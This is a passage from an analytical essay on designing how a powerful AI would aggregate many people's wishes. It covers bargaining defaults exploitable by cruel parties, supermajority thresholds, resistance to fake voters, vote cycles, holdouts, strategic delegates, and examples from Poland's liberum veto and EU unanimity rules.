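The argument also depends on harm being able to far outweigh benefit, which Yudkowsky calls "negative skew". This seems plausible for people as they are now, since many would probably refuse an hour of the worst possible pain in exchange for 99 hours of the greatest pleasure. A critic replies that minds designed for happiness might be able to feel joy as intensely as pain. In that case, the −1 row of the table would apply and the cruel person could get only 2%. But the people whose delegates are bargaining have ordinary human minds, and a cruel person might ask the AI to create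 minds designed to suffer.

Another critic compares the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominates a decision, and says it fails if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. Cederborg replies that one in 100, or even one in 1,000, is not a tiny chance. In Yudkowsky's example, the one person could still take everything if the limit were −100. But a limit does restrict how much harm people would agree to. With one fanatic in 100, the heretics will accept a guaranteed punishment only if it is less than a hundredth as bad as the worst possible one. Cederborg thinks a powerful AI could always devise something far worse than its victim could comprehend. This is the weakest step in his scenario, because there may be a limit to how bad things can get for a person, no matter what the AI devises.

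The last premise is about how the delegates bargain. The figure of −0.01 shows the most that the 99 would concede, and they might concede much less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The standard Nash solution multiplies together each party's gain over the default and picks the outcome with the largest product. The asymmetric version first raises each gain to the power of that party's weight. Let x be the share of resources that goes to the cruel person, and let v be how much he values having everything, on a scale where harming everyone is worth 1. His default is worth 0.01 to him, so the formula maximises

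(vx − 0.01)^0.01 × (1.01 − x)^0.99

which gives x = 0.0101 + 0.0099/v. If he values having everything as much as harming everyone (v = 1), he gets 2%. If he values it only a fiftieth as much, he gets about half. The formula therefore gives most to someone who cares about little except hurting people.

A fanatic who cares only about the expected amount of harm might not reach a deal. He would give up a 1% chance of −10,000 only for a guaranteed punishment of −100 or worse, but the heretics would accept nothing worse than −99.01. Without a deal, the majority would outvote him.

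A complete takeover therefore requires a combination of unfavourable assumptions. But even without a takeover, the default gives people more bargaining power the more harm they want to do, which is reason enough to reject it.

### Using "do nothing" as a floor

If the AI does nothing by default, and this is worth 0 to everyone, nobody will agree to an outcome worth less than 0 to them. The cruel person can still refuse a deal, but his refusal does no more damage than anyone else's. Under unanimity, that damage may still be large, because the others' default has only risen from −0.01 to 0 and any hold-out, cruel or not, can demand nearly everything. Under the two-thirds rule, one refusal can't block a deal.

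The protection depends on how good the world would be without the AI. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, there is a 1% chance that a rival system brings about an outcome worth −100 to everyone who minds it, and otherwise life stays at 0. The default is then worth −1 to those people. Someone who doesn't mind the outcome, perhaps because he expects to die before it happens, has the same kind of power over the others that the cruel person had under the lottery.

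A commenter on Cederborg's argument points out that powerful parties also compare any deal with what they could take by force. If the no-agreement outcome gives a military power less than that, it has a reason to attack or seize the project. But giving every party what it could win in a fight rewards people for arming themselves. Designers can choose which of these problems to risk, but they can't fully avoid both.

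The lottery could also have a floor, so that the person chosen at random could pick only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if the AI had done nothing. In Yudkowsky's example, the cruel person could then take everything but couldn't push anyone below 0. The others' default would be 0.99, so they would give up at most 1%, just as they would for a merely selfish person. The AI would have to estimate what doing nothing is worth to each person, and people who would do well without the AI would get higher floors. New minds would need floors too, or the winner could create some to hurt them.

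### Giving people a say over wishes about themselves

Cederborg would change the rules so that the AI counts a wish about a person only if the wish expresses concern for her wellbeing or she would approve of its being counted. The same rule applies to everyone. In the example of 100 people, the AI would ignore the cruel person's wish to hurt the others. If his next choice were to keep everything for himself, his bargaining power would fall to 1%.

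He argues that the underlying problem is wider than the random default. If an AI does whatever a group of billions of people wants, one person has almost no influence over which wishes about her it adopts, and no particular reason to expect those wishes to be kind. An AI that follows his rule avoids this problem and can still take its goals from everyone. He considers some influence of this kind necessary for a safe design, though far from sufficient. He also thinks no version of CEV can provide it, because an AI that does what humanity as a whole wants lets humanity as a whole decide which wishes about each person to adopt.

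It is hard to decide whom a wish is about. A mother's wish that a violent neighbour be kept away from her child is about the neighbour, who would not approve of it. To honour it, the AI would have to treat it as a wish about the child, but then many hostile wishes could pass as wishes about the people their holders claim to protect. A persecutor may sincerely believe that punishment saves the victim's soul, so the wish to punish her looks like concern for her wellbeing. Someone could also wish to turn the whole planet into a monument, which would kill everyone even though the wish mentions nobody. The rule also gives people a reason to develop forms of hostility that its wording doesn't cover.

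People in the discussion suggested other protections. Each person could have other people's knowledge of her existence erased, so that nobody could wish her harm. Cederborg replies that his fanatics want all heretics punished, whether or not they know them. Another suggestion is that nobody should have to remain in an outcome without her consent, even if the only way out is death. That would limit how long someone could suffer, but the fanatics could still leave her a choice between punishment and death.

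A third suggestion is to leave fanatics out of the extrapolation base. Whoever decided who counts as a fanatic would then have the power to exclude opponents. Under the parliamentary rule, the remaining people who most wanted to harm others would still have the most bargaining power relative to their numbers.

### Making someone else's default worse

So far the default has been fixed before the bargaining starts. John Nash also studied bargaining with what he called variable threats, in which each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Suppose two parties can share a total of M dollars if they agree, and that they split the gain from agreement equally. Each then receives

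M/2 + (own default − other party's default)/2

Only the difference between the two defaults matters, so a party can gain as much by lowering the other's default as by raising its own. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes someone who acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm to a rival at no cost to himself. He can then demand $500 for not using it. Even if using it would cost him $400, the difference would still move $600 in his favour, and he could demand $300. He doesn't pay the $400 as long as the rival gives in.

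A party's best way to prepare depends on the default that applies when there is no agreement. If the AI will do nothing, the party can sabotage the systems that others would fall back on. If the AI will protect present arrangements, the party can gain by seizing what it can before they are fixed. Under the random default, it can try to become crueller or produce crueller delegates, because only the harm it would choose matters.

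A party can sometimes worsen a default just by adding an option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each party's worst available outcome as the disagreement point. In one of their examples, a funder is undecided between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Grant | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
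| Promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Fighting a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two theories have equal weight. Without the rat experiment, their worst outcomes are 10 and 0. Multiplying each option's gains over these outcomes gives 5 × 9 = 45 for the disease grant and 0 for each of the other two, so the disease grant wins. Adding the rat experiment lowers the first theory's worst outcome to −50. The products become 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease grant, so cash wins. The humans-only side gains from an application that nobody would fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose working out the worst outcomes without any option that another option beats for one party and at least matches for the other. This excludes the rat experiment, because promoting veganism is better for one party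 and at least as good for the other.

Diffractor's remedy is to change what the parties would do if the talks failed. Each should do what is best for itself given what the other is doing, and neither should choose an action only because the other fears it. They then split what they would gain over that outcome by agreeing. A party no longer benefits from threatening something that would hurt itself, because it wouldn't choose to carry out the threat.

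Many pairs of actions usually meet the condition, some much better for one side than the other, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. It is also unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties. A commenter suggests using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but admits that nobody can observe this if the parties always reach agreement.

Threat-resistant rules of this kind also do little about Cederborg's fanatic. If he really wants other people to suffer, harming them is his best option when the talks fail, so his threat passes the test. Another commenter notes that parties could change their preferences before bargaining to get a better starting point. For example, a person could learn to enjoy a rival's suffering, so that threatening to cause it would no longer be a bluff.

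## Setting the threshold

The threshold determines how many people it takes to cast a veto, while the damage a veto does depends on the default. If the AI acts only when at least q of n people agree, any q people can make it act and are called a forcing group. Blocking the action takes n − q + 1 people, because that leaves fewer than q in favour. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so each extra person needed to force an action means one fewer is needed to block it.

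| Votes required out of 100 | Smallest forcing group | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 67 | 67 | 34 |
| 90 | 90 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

The right place on this scale depends on how much people stand to lose. Suppose each supporter of an action gains G units on average and each opponent loses L. The action does more good than harm if the supporters' share of the votes exceeds L/(L + G). The threshold should therefore be half if losses and gains are the same size, two thirds if losses are twice as large as gains, and 90% if they are nine times as large. With 100 people, unanimity is right only if losses are more than 99 times as large as gains. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017) derives this formula and notes that the threshold doesn't depend on the chance of being an opponent, because the number of opponents is known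 from the vote.

They also ran an experiment to see whether people choose sensible thresholds. The 130 participants, in groups of five, proposed a voting rule for each of 21 sets of possible gains and losses before they knew what they themselves would gain or lose. With a possible gain of €2 and a possible loss of €5, for example, the best rule requires four votes out of five. Participants adjusted their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough. A rule that lets one person settle the outcome was best in a third of the tasks, but 73% of participants never proposed one. Their choices would have wasted more than a third of the possible gains. A designer who asks a panel of volunteers to set the threshold should therefore expect the threshold to protect small minorities too little.

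### Leaving room for fake votes

A higher threshold can make up for sybils (fake voters) that identity checks miss. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) takes the status quo as the default and looks for rules with two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means that fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of most genuine voters. Liveness means that genuine voters can change it even if every fake voter votes no.

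If a share σ of the votes is fake, a proposal should pass only if more than 1/2 + σ/2 of all votes are yes. Then, even if every fake vote is a yes, the genuine yes votes make up more than 1/2 + σ/2 − σ = (1 − σ)/2 of the total. Genuine voters cast 1 − σ of the total, so more than half of them voted yes. With any lower threshold, fake votes could pass a proposal that fewer than half of the genuine voters support.

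If every fake voter votes no, yes votes can make up at most 1 − σ of the total, which exceeds the threshold of 1/2 + σ/2 only if σ is below one third. A proposal then passes only if the share of genuine voters in favour exceeds (1 + σ)/(2 − 2σ).

| Share of votes that are fake | Total support must exceed | Genuine support must exceed, if all fakes vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
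| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| One third | 67% | 100% |

These thresholds guarantee only that a majority of genuine voters agree. If the designer wants two thirds of them to agree, the same argument gives a threshold of 2/3 + σ/3, and genuine voters lose the power to act once more than a quarter of the votes are fake. For 90% agreement, the limit is one fake vote in eleven. The limit falls as the required level of genuine agreement rises, and if the rule requires unanimity, a single fake vote can block action.

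If a designer keeps the threshold at 67 when ten of the 100 voters are fake, actions become easier both to force and to block. If the fakes vote yes, 57 of the 90 genuine voters can force an action. If they vote no, 24 genuine voters can block one.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating σ by closely checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. This works for false accounts but not for copied minds, which may not count as fakes.

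The proof also assumes that every genuine person votes. If ten of 100 registered voters are fake and only 20 of the 90 genuine ones turn out, the fakes cast a third of the votes. *Safe Voting* (2020) deals with this problem. In its example, a proposal needs more than 90% of the votes and two fakes vote no, so it takes 19 genuine yes votes to pass. An AI that extrapolated everyone's values would have full turnout, but the problem would return if it left indifferent people out of the count.

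To decide an amount, such as how much electricity the AI may use, Shahaf and colleagues start with the median answer. If it is higher than the current value, they discard the highest answers, up to the number that might be fake, and take the median again. Suppose the limit is now 10 units, 55 of 100 people want 20, and 45 want to keep it at 10. If ten votes may be fake, the AI discards ten of the answers of 20. That leaves 45 on each side, and the limit stays at 10. If 60 people had wanted 20, the limit would have risen.

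### The case for unanimity

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask what threshold a person would choose before knowing which side she will be on in later votes. She would consider two things. One is the harm that other people's decisions may do to her. That harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because she can then block any decision that would hurt her.

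The other cost is that of reaching a decision. It rises slowly at first, because a group that needs 51 of 100 votes can turn to someone else if one member asks for too much. Near unanimity, the group has hardly anyone else to turn to, so the most stubborn members get the best terms. Buchanan and Tullock think this cost might approach infinity in a large group if it includes the deals that never happen. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

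*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that if saving time and effort were all that mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship. An AI could remove much of this burden, since simulated delegates might finish in seconds a negotiation that would take people years. That seems to strengthen the case for unanimity, but however fast the bargaining, each person could still withhold her consent to get better terms.

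Honest mistakes can also block good proposals under a unanimity rule. If each of 100 people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good proposal, the proposal passes 0.6% of the time under unanimity and 99% of the time if it needs only 90 votes.

A threshold of 90 can be much less safe than a threshold of 100. A person whom everyone else wants to harm gets no protection from a threshold of 90, or even 99. Her expected harm stays high until the threshold reaches 100, then drops to zero. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) shows why this matters for Buchanan and Tullock's method, which is sure to give a single best threshold somewhere in the middle only if the curve of total costs is convex, meaning that it bends upwards throughout. Otherwise the best choice may be unanimity or leaving the matter to private decisions, and there may be several equally good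 thresholds.

Buchanan and Tullock's argument also holds only if people are unsure which side they will be on. They admit that it has little relevance to a society with permanent groups where one clearly dominates. It is no more relevant to people who can already predict the result of the AI's count.

### Why unanimity favours the status quo

Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' homes. They say that if the smoke does enough damage, everyone can agree to a plan that taxes the neighbours and subsidises the owners for installing a filter. The neighbours have to pay because the factory is already producing smoke and its owners can veto any change.

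The political scientist Douglas Rae objects to this feature of unanimity in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). He argues that universal consent is logically impossible because leaving things as they are is also a decision, and people who want change have not consented to it. In his example, unanimity would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child.

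*Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) counts how often a person can expect to see a policy she wants fail or a policy she opposes pass, and treats the two as equally bad. If each member is equally likely to vote either way, simple majority rule minimises the total. A higher threshold makes sense for someone who minds unwanted change more than unwanted stability. This is the comparison of L with G again, and choosing a high threshold means assuming that the AI's actions will hurt opponents more than its inaction hurts everyone else.

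Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, take seriously the objection that a two-thirds rule favors the status quo. In their example, three of five voters want change and two don't, so the status quo stays, and it would still stay if all five switched sides. But they reply that anyone who rejects this advantage needs some other way to judge whether the status quo is legitimate, and Buchanan doubted that any test independent of agreement exists.

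Their reply is stronger against someone who wants to drop the agreement requirement than against someone who wants to change the default. If an AI had a reliable test of legitimacy, it could apply the test directly and would hardly need a vote. But the designer could choose a default other than the status quo. If the AI fed sick children whether or not a vote succeeded, the owner of the fur coats could no longer veto this.

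### Cycles and the order of votes

With more than two options, a group can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, even though no member has circular preferences. A higher threshold makes such voting cycles harder to produce.

A group completes a cycle of m options by approving m changes, the last of which returns it to the first option. Nobody can favour every change, because that would mean preferring the first option to itself. Each of the n people therefore votes no at least once, which leaves at most n(m − 1) yes votes, or n(m − 1)/m per change on average. A threshold above this figure prevents the cycle. With 100 people, a threshold of 51 allows cycles of three options, 67 allows only cycles of four or more, and 90 allows only cycles of ten or more. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) points out that, without some restriction on preferences, cycles are possible under every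 threshold except unanimity.

Whoever orders the votes can exploit this. Suppose the status quo is A and there are four groups of 25 people.

| Group | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, E, D, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, E, D, C |
| 3 | C, B, A, E, D |
| 4 | D, C, B, A, E |

An organiser proposes replacing A with B, then B with C, C with D, and D with E. Each change passes by 75 votes to 25, more than two thirds, yet all 100 people prefer A to E. She could stop at B, C or D if she preferred one of them. People who foresaw the move to E would reject the first change, but the organiser has no reason to announce her plan.

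Shahaf and colleagues' procedure prevents this. It discards every option that lacks the required supermajority over the status quo. In the example, only B survives, so the AI moves from A to B and stops. If several options survive, one must beat each of the others by the same supermajority to win. Otherwise, the status quo stays.

Under the last condition, opponents of change can try to block a popular plan by proposing a near-copy of it. If people split evenly between the two versions, neither wins and the status quo stays, even if everyone would prefer either version. A designer could prevent this by having people choose the best version by simple majority and then holding a supermajority vote on whether to adopt it, though that brings back some of the organiser's power.

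A threshold of about 64% is enough to prevent cycles if opinions are similar in a particular way. Each person's favourite outcome can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue. Caplin and Nalebuff's assumption about individual preferences holds, for example, if everyone prefers whichever outcome is closer to her own favourite. They also assume that people's favourites have a concave density, clustering in a single region and thinning out towards its edges.

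Under these conditions, any straight cut through the average of everyone's favourite outcomes leaves at least 1/e of the people, about 37%, on each side, however many issues there are. At most about 63% can therefore prefer any given alternative to the average, so no alternative can beat it under a 64% threshold. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) prove a similar result under more general conditions.

The four groups in the table don't meet these conditions, because they form separate camps with nobody in between. Moral and religious disagreements may well resemble these camps more than a single cluster. Even if opinions start out in a single cluster, a campaign that drives people into hostile camps can make cycles possible again.

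### Acts that nobody can undo

An irreversible act calls for a higher threshold because waiting keeps both options open. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can start an irreversible project now or vote again later. At the first vote, each person knows whether she would gain from the project in the first period but not whether she would gain in the second. If gaining and losing are equally likely and the project's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the best threshold for a large group is between 64% and 67%. Simple majority is worse than any higher threshold, including unanimity.

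A higher threshold can also make people less cautious. Someone who would lose from a good project today may support it anyway, because she fears the group will fail to reach the threshold later, when she might gain.

The result is close to Caplin and Nalebuff's 64%, but the two models are about different problems, so the similar figures are not evidence that two thirds is the right threshold for an AI. In Messner and Polborn's model, losses are on the same scale as gains. If an AI's mistake could kill people, L/(L + G) would be much closer to 1.

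They also consider projects that the group can stop only with the same majority it needed to start them. The best threshold is then as high as 75%. Once a project starts, it becomes the new status quo, and people who benefit from it can defend it. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 people can keep a failed project going, and under unanimity one person can. An act that the AI could easily reverse may therefore be irreversible in practice.

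The designer can avoid this by letting permission lapse unless enough people renew it. If an action needs 67 of 100 votes at every renewal, 34 opponents can end it, but they can also demand a concession each time.

In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) study a population that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union it can never rejoin. If people could reverse either choice, simple majority would be best. When leaving is permanent, a simple majority may vote to leave even though everyone would rather stay forever. If people expect the others to vote to leave soon, they see little value in staying a little longer, so those who would gain in the short term vote to leave now. A high enough threshold prevents this by making an early exit less likely.

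In their model, setting the threshold too low can do far more damage than setting it too high. The loss from too low a threshold can grow without limit as people give more weight to the future. Where leaving is likely to be a good idea, the loss from too high a threshold stays below the most one person can gain in a single period, because opponents who expect a long delay start voting to leave. This is some reason to err on the high side with an AI, but a hold-out or a fanatic might never give way.

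Before the 2016 referendum, the Brexit campaigner Nigel Farage said that a narrow defeat would be "unfinished business" but that losing by two to one would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar show that a rule like this can help. If a large enough win for staying is also permanent, and a closer result leads to another vote, people who care enough about the future no longer vote to leave merely because they expect others to. An AI could likewise drop a plan for good after a heavy defeat. But Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, finds that when a committee must keep voting until one side reaches a supermajority, and delay harms its members, power moves from the median voter to more extreme ones.

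No threshold protects against a mistake that everyone shares. If each of 100 people had an independent 10% chance of wrongly supporting a disastrous plan, the plan would almost never get a two-thirds majority. But if the AI misled all of them with the same faulty prediction, the plan could pass unanimously. An irreversible act therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the same prediction, such as a small trial.

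### When to use separate thresholds

Buchanan and Tullock would use different thresholds for different kinds of decision, with something close to unanimity for changes to people's basic rights. They compare this to zoning rules under which nearly all the neighbours may have to consent before an owner can change how a plot is used. A designer could require 51 of 100 votes for a reversible act and 90 for an irreversible one. This makes sense if the AI can reliably tell the two apart and can undo a reversible act without the consent of those who benefit from it.

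A higher threshold for irreversible acts gives people a reason to pass them off as reversible. People could also divide an irreversible act into small steps that can each be undone, as the organiser did in moving the group from A to E. The AI should therefore judge each step by where it is likely to lead, and apply the higher threshold while it can still turn back.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If an epidemic is spreading, deaths during a delay are as permanent as deaths from a bad treatment, so the argument for a high threshold is much weaker. Rae quotes Rousseau's advice that urgent matters may be decided by smaller margins. But if urgency lowers the threshold, people who can't get 90 votes have a reason to create an emergency or delay a decision until it becomes urgent. The designer can limit this by allowing only temporary measures under the lower threshold, such as a quarantine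 that ends after a month, and requiring 90 votes for anything permanent.

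## Limiting what a veto can buy

In the worked case, the proposal gives each of 100 people 10 units. Under unanimity, a hold-out can demand up to 990 units, the total the other 99 would lose if she vetoed the proposal. If they gave her all of it, she would have 1,000 units and they would have gained nothing.

Under the two-thirds rule, blocking takes 34 people, which leaves only 66 to pay them. The blockers can demand at most 660 units, or about 19 each.

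The 34 blockers will also find it hard to hold out for 10 units from each of the other 66 voters, because the AI can act as soon as one blocker changes sides. If the 66 instead offer 20 units to the first blocker who agrees to vote yes, they each pay about 0.3 units rather than 10. The blocker who accepts gets slightly more than her share of the joint demand, and the other 33 get only the 10 units that the proposal gives everyone. Each blocker can foresee this and would rather sell her vote for 5 units than let another blocker sell first. The price can fall almost to zero, since even a blocker who gets no payment gains 10 units when the AI acts.

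| Votes required out of 100 | Smallest blocking group | Most it can demand | Demand per blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| 67 | 34 | 660 | 19 |
| 90 | 11 | 890 | 81 |
| 99 | 2 | 980 | 490 |
| 100 | 1 | 990 | 990 |

Voters do not compete in this way under a unanimity rule, because paying one person does not remove the need for anyone else's vote. If ten people each demand 95 units, they want 950 in total, but the other 90 gain only 900 from the proposal, so it fails. A lone hold-out can get the full 990, but only if she convinces the others that she would rather lose her own 10 units than back down, which she can do without bluffing if she really wants to hurt them.

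Blockers can avoid undercutting one another if they can make binding promises. Forty blockers could lose six members and still block, though they could demand at most 15 units each. A designer who relies on competition between blockers should therefore refuse to enforce agreements to vote no. However, copies of a single mind might stay together without a contract.

### Bargaining experiments

Economists study this problem with a game devised by David Baron and John Ferejohn. One member of a group, chosen at random, proposes how to divide some money, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the money usually shrinks and the group draws a new proposer. In the standard solution, the first proposal always passes, because the proposer offers the people whose votes she needs just enough to win their support.

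Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 people at Oxford play this game in groups of three. Each group started with £20 and lost 10% of what remained after every failed round. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap arises because the proposer needs two other votes under unanimity instead of one. But individuals were also harder to please under unanimity. When offered about 30%, the smallest share they should accept in theory, they refused 64% of the time, compared with 48% under majority rule.

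This is probably because a person who refuses under majority rule may get nothing in the next round. In the last ten games, more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one of the three people nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave everyone at least 30%.

Refusing an offer gained people little. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow under unanimity, people turned down an average of 28% and were then offered an average of 32%. But refusing cost the group £2 of its £20, so the offer rose by only 16p, from £5.60 (28% of £20) to £5.76 (32% of £18).

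People may also refuse an agreement to get a better offer. In an experiment in *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025), two people each privately knew what they would receive if there was no deal, and a third tried to buy their votes. Under unanimity, the two had a reason to vote no at first so that the buyer would think they needed a large payment. The experiment confirmed this and found fewer agreements than under majority rule. If an AI already knew what each person stood to gain, people would not have this reason to refuse, but a stubborn person could still hold out.

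Other experiments give a veto to only one member. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) showed that, in theory, that member takes everything. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) found that committees with a veto holder took longer to decide and that the veto holder was much less willing to compromise than the others. *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) gives figures from an earlier version of that work. In the treatment where delay cost little, 54% of games ended in the first round, and the average game lasted 1.95 rounds. When the veto holder shared the money with just one other person, she got 62% if she had made the proposal and 52% if she had accepted someone else's. The theory predicted 92% and 80%.

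Drouvelis and colleagues also ran their own version, with 120 points to divide among three people. A member with a veto earned 70 points on average, compared with 41 when any two members could pass a proposal. The veto holder's average rose to 79 in the last four games as people learned to use their power.

They then added a fourth member, so that the three weaker members could pass a proposal without the strong one. Those three formed the winning coalition in only 12% of games. Even so, the two original weaker members' average earnings rose from 25 points to 30, although four people now shared the same 120 points. In the later games, when the strong member made a deal with one weaker member, she took 66 points instead of 77. The option of passing a proposal without her reduced her share, even though the others seldom used it.

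### Evidence in favour of unanimity

The fear of exclusion that keeps people's demands low can also make them settle too early. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020) ran an experiment with 288 people in which waiting could pay off. Groups of three started with $24 to divide. In one version, each later round was equally likely to offer $24 or $96, but after every failed round the game had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for anyone.

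Groups using unanimity divided $56.25 on average, compared with $47.13 under majority rule. Under majority rule, 38% of groups settled for $24, compared with 9% under unanimity. Once $96 was available, unanimity groups were no more likely than majority-rule groups to reject a proposal. When the larger amount was $48, or when the amount stayed at $24, the two rules did about equally well. An AI project that improves with further study may resemble the $96 version, while one that won't get any better resembles the version fixed at $24.

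Agranov and colleagues let people talk before each proposal, which probably explains part of the difference from Miller and Vanberg's result. According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), free discussion greatly reduces delay under unanimity because people talk publicly about fairness and make more equal proposals. Under majority rule, they send the proposer private messages naming the lowest share they would accept, so talking intensifies competition. But discussion helps less when it takes up valuable time. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk made the game more likely to end without a deal, and groups using unanimity talked longer.

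These experiments used very small groups. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found more delay under unanimity in both small and large groups, but its large groups had only seven members. A group of 100 people, let alone billions, is much more likely to include at least one person who will refuse whatever the others offer.

### Choosing a delegate who is hard to please

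A person who would give in too easily can send someone else to bargain for her. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1956, and other researchers later argued that sending an enthusiast could be better. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) shows how the choice depends on the majority required.

In his model, districts decide whether to carry out a joint project. Each district first picks a delegate, who may value the project more or less than the district does. Everyone can see how much each delegate values it. The exact benefits then become known, and a randomly chosen delegate forms a coalition just large enough to pass a proposal. Its members agree whether to go ahead and who pays whom. They can also tax the districts outside the coalition, up to a limit.

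Within the coalition, eager delegates pay more because the others know how much they want the project, while reluctant delegates pay less or receive compensation. In a large population, each unit of reluctance gains the delegate's district about one unit, as long as the delegate is in the coalition and the project still goes ahead.

Suppose that 100 delegates bargain under unanimity and split their total gain equally. If they all value the proposal at 10 units, nobody pays anything. Now suppose one person sends a delegate who believes that the proposal would leave her 490 units worse off. The delegates see a total gain of 990 − 490 = 500, or 5 each. For her delegate to see a gain of 5, the others must pay her 495. She really gains 10 from the proposal, so she ends up with 505, and each of the other 99 ends up with 5. If three people send such delegates, the total appears to be 970 − 1,470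 = −500, so the delegates reject the proposal and all 100 people miss out on a gain of 10 units each.

A lower majority requirement gives districts a reason to choose enthusiastic delegates instead of reluctant ones. The coalition can tax the districts it leaves out, so a smaller coalition has more districts to tax and fewer members to share the proceeds. This makes membership more valuable. An enthusiastic delegate is more likely to get in because the person forming the coalition prefers delegates who will pay a lot for the project. A higher requirement weakens this incentive, and unanimity removes it because every district is in the coalition.

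If delegates valued the project as their districts did, unanimity would be the best rule in this model, since the coalition would have to consider everyone's losses. But because districts send reluctant delegates, unanimity blocks too many good projects, and a lower threshold is better. Like a high threshold, a limit on how much the majority can take from outsiders makes enthusiastic delegates less useful, so Harstad treats the two as substitutes. A designer who adopts both may end up with a system that almost never acts.

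AI delegates would make this strategy easier. A person could train one to any degree of reluctance and publish its instructions so that the others knew it would not give way. The delegate might not be lying, because it could actually value the proposal less than the person does, so an AI that checked delegates only for honesty would miss the problem.

In Harstad's model, a district has less reason to choose a delegate with distorted views when he also makes decisions at home, because those decisions will be worse. If the harm at home is great enough, unanimity again becomes the best rule. A designer could require each person to bargain through the same AI that manages her own affairs, but that person could easily keep a second AI for private use. A safer design would have the central AI build every delegate by the same method from the values of the person it represents. A person could then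 bias her delegate only by changing her own values.

### Poland and the European Union

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could use the *liberum veto* to end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. This first happened in 1652. Foreign governments later paid deputies to use the veto, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but Poland's neighbours had already taken part of its territory and soon took the rest.

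The same kind of bribery would be cheap in the worked case. An outsider who wants to stop the AI needs to pay one person slightly more than the 10 units she would lose. Under the two-thirds rule, he may have to pay 34 people a total of about 340 units, though people who think their votes won't matter may sell them for less.

As of 2026, the European Union's treaties require all 27 member states to agree on most foreign-policy decisions. In December 2023, Hungary threatened to block the opening of membership talks with Ukraine. The day before the summit, the European Commission released about €10 billion in funds that it had withheld from Hungary. The Commission said that Hungary had met its conditions on judicial reform, while critics called the money a payment for Hungary's vote. At the summit, Hungary's prime minister left the room while the other leaders approved the talks. Cases like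 this show why it is hard to tell a concession from an unrelated decision.

EU sanctions on Russia give a hold-out repeated chances to use its veto, because many of them lapse unless every government agrees to renew them. In December 2025, the EU used an emergency economic provision to keep Russian central bank assets frozen without a unanimous renewal. This removed one veto, but it also showed how a majority can avoid a unanimity requirement by reclassifying a decision. A milder alternative in the EU treaties lets a state abstain and not apply the decision itself. An AI could similarly let people opt out of actions that affect only those who accept them, but not of an action that changes everyone's environment.

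Unanimity has also limited changes to the EU's own rules. *From Unanimity to Consensus* (König and Slapin, 2006) explains that when every state has a veto, the one closest to the status quo can prevent any larger change. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who chaired a convention on a European constitution, replaced unanimity with a looser consensus and allowed no formal votes. The convention agreed to changes on 15 of 26 issues. But every state still had to ratify the result, and French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005.

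### Refusing to negotiate

The simplest remedy is a yes-or-no vote on a fixed proposal, which leaves a hold-out nothing to bargain for. This works only if the hold-out believes that the AI will let a good proposal fail, and people will press the AI to try again.

A fixed vote also gives power to whoever writes the proposal. A proposer could offer each of the other 99 people 0.1 units and keep 990.1. They would still be better off than under the default, so under a fixed vote they should all accept. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes an experiment in which groups of five either voted on proposals immediately or could amend them first. Immediate votes produced no delay but gave proposers a larger share. *Dissertation abstract* (2007), which covers the veto experiment by Kagel and colleagues, recommends limiting veto holders' right to make proposals. A designer could go further and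 have the AI write every proposal by a published formula, such as equal gains for everyone. The AI could then reopen a proposal only if someone objected and gave a reason it could check.

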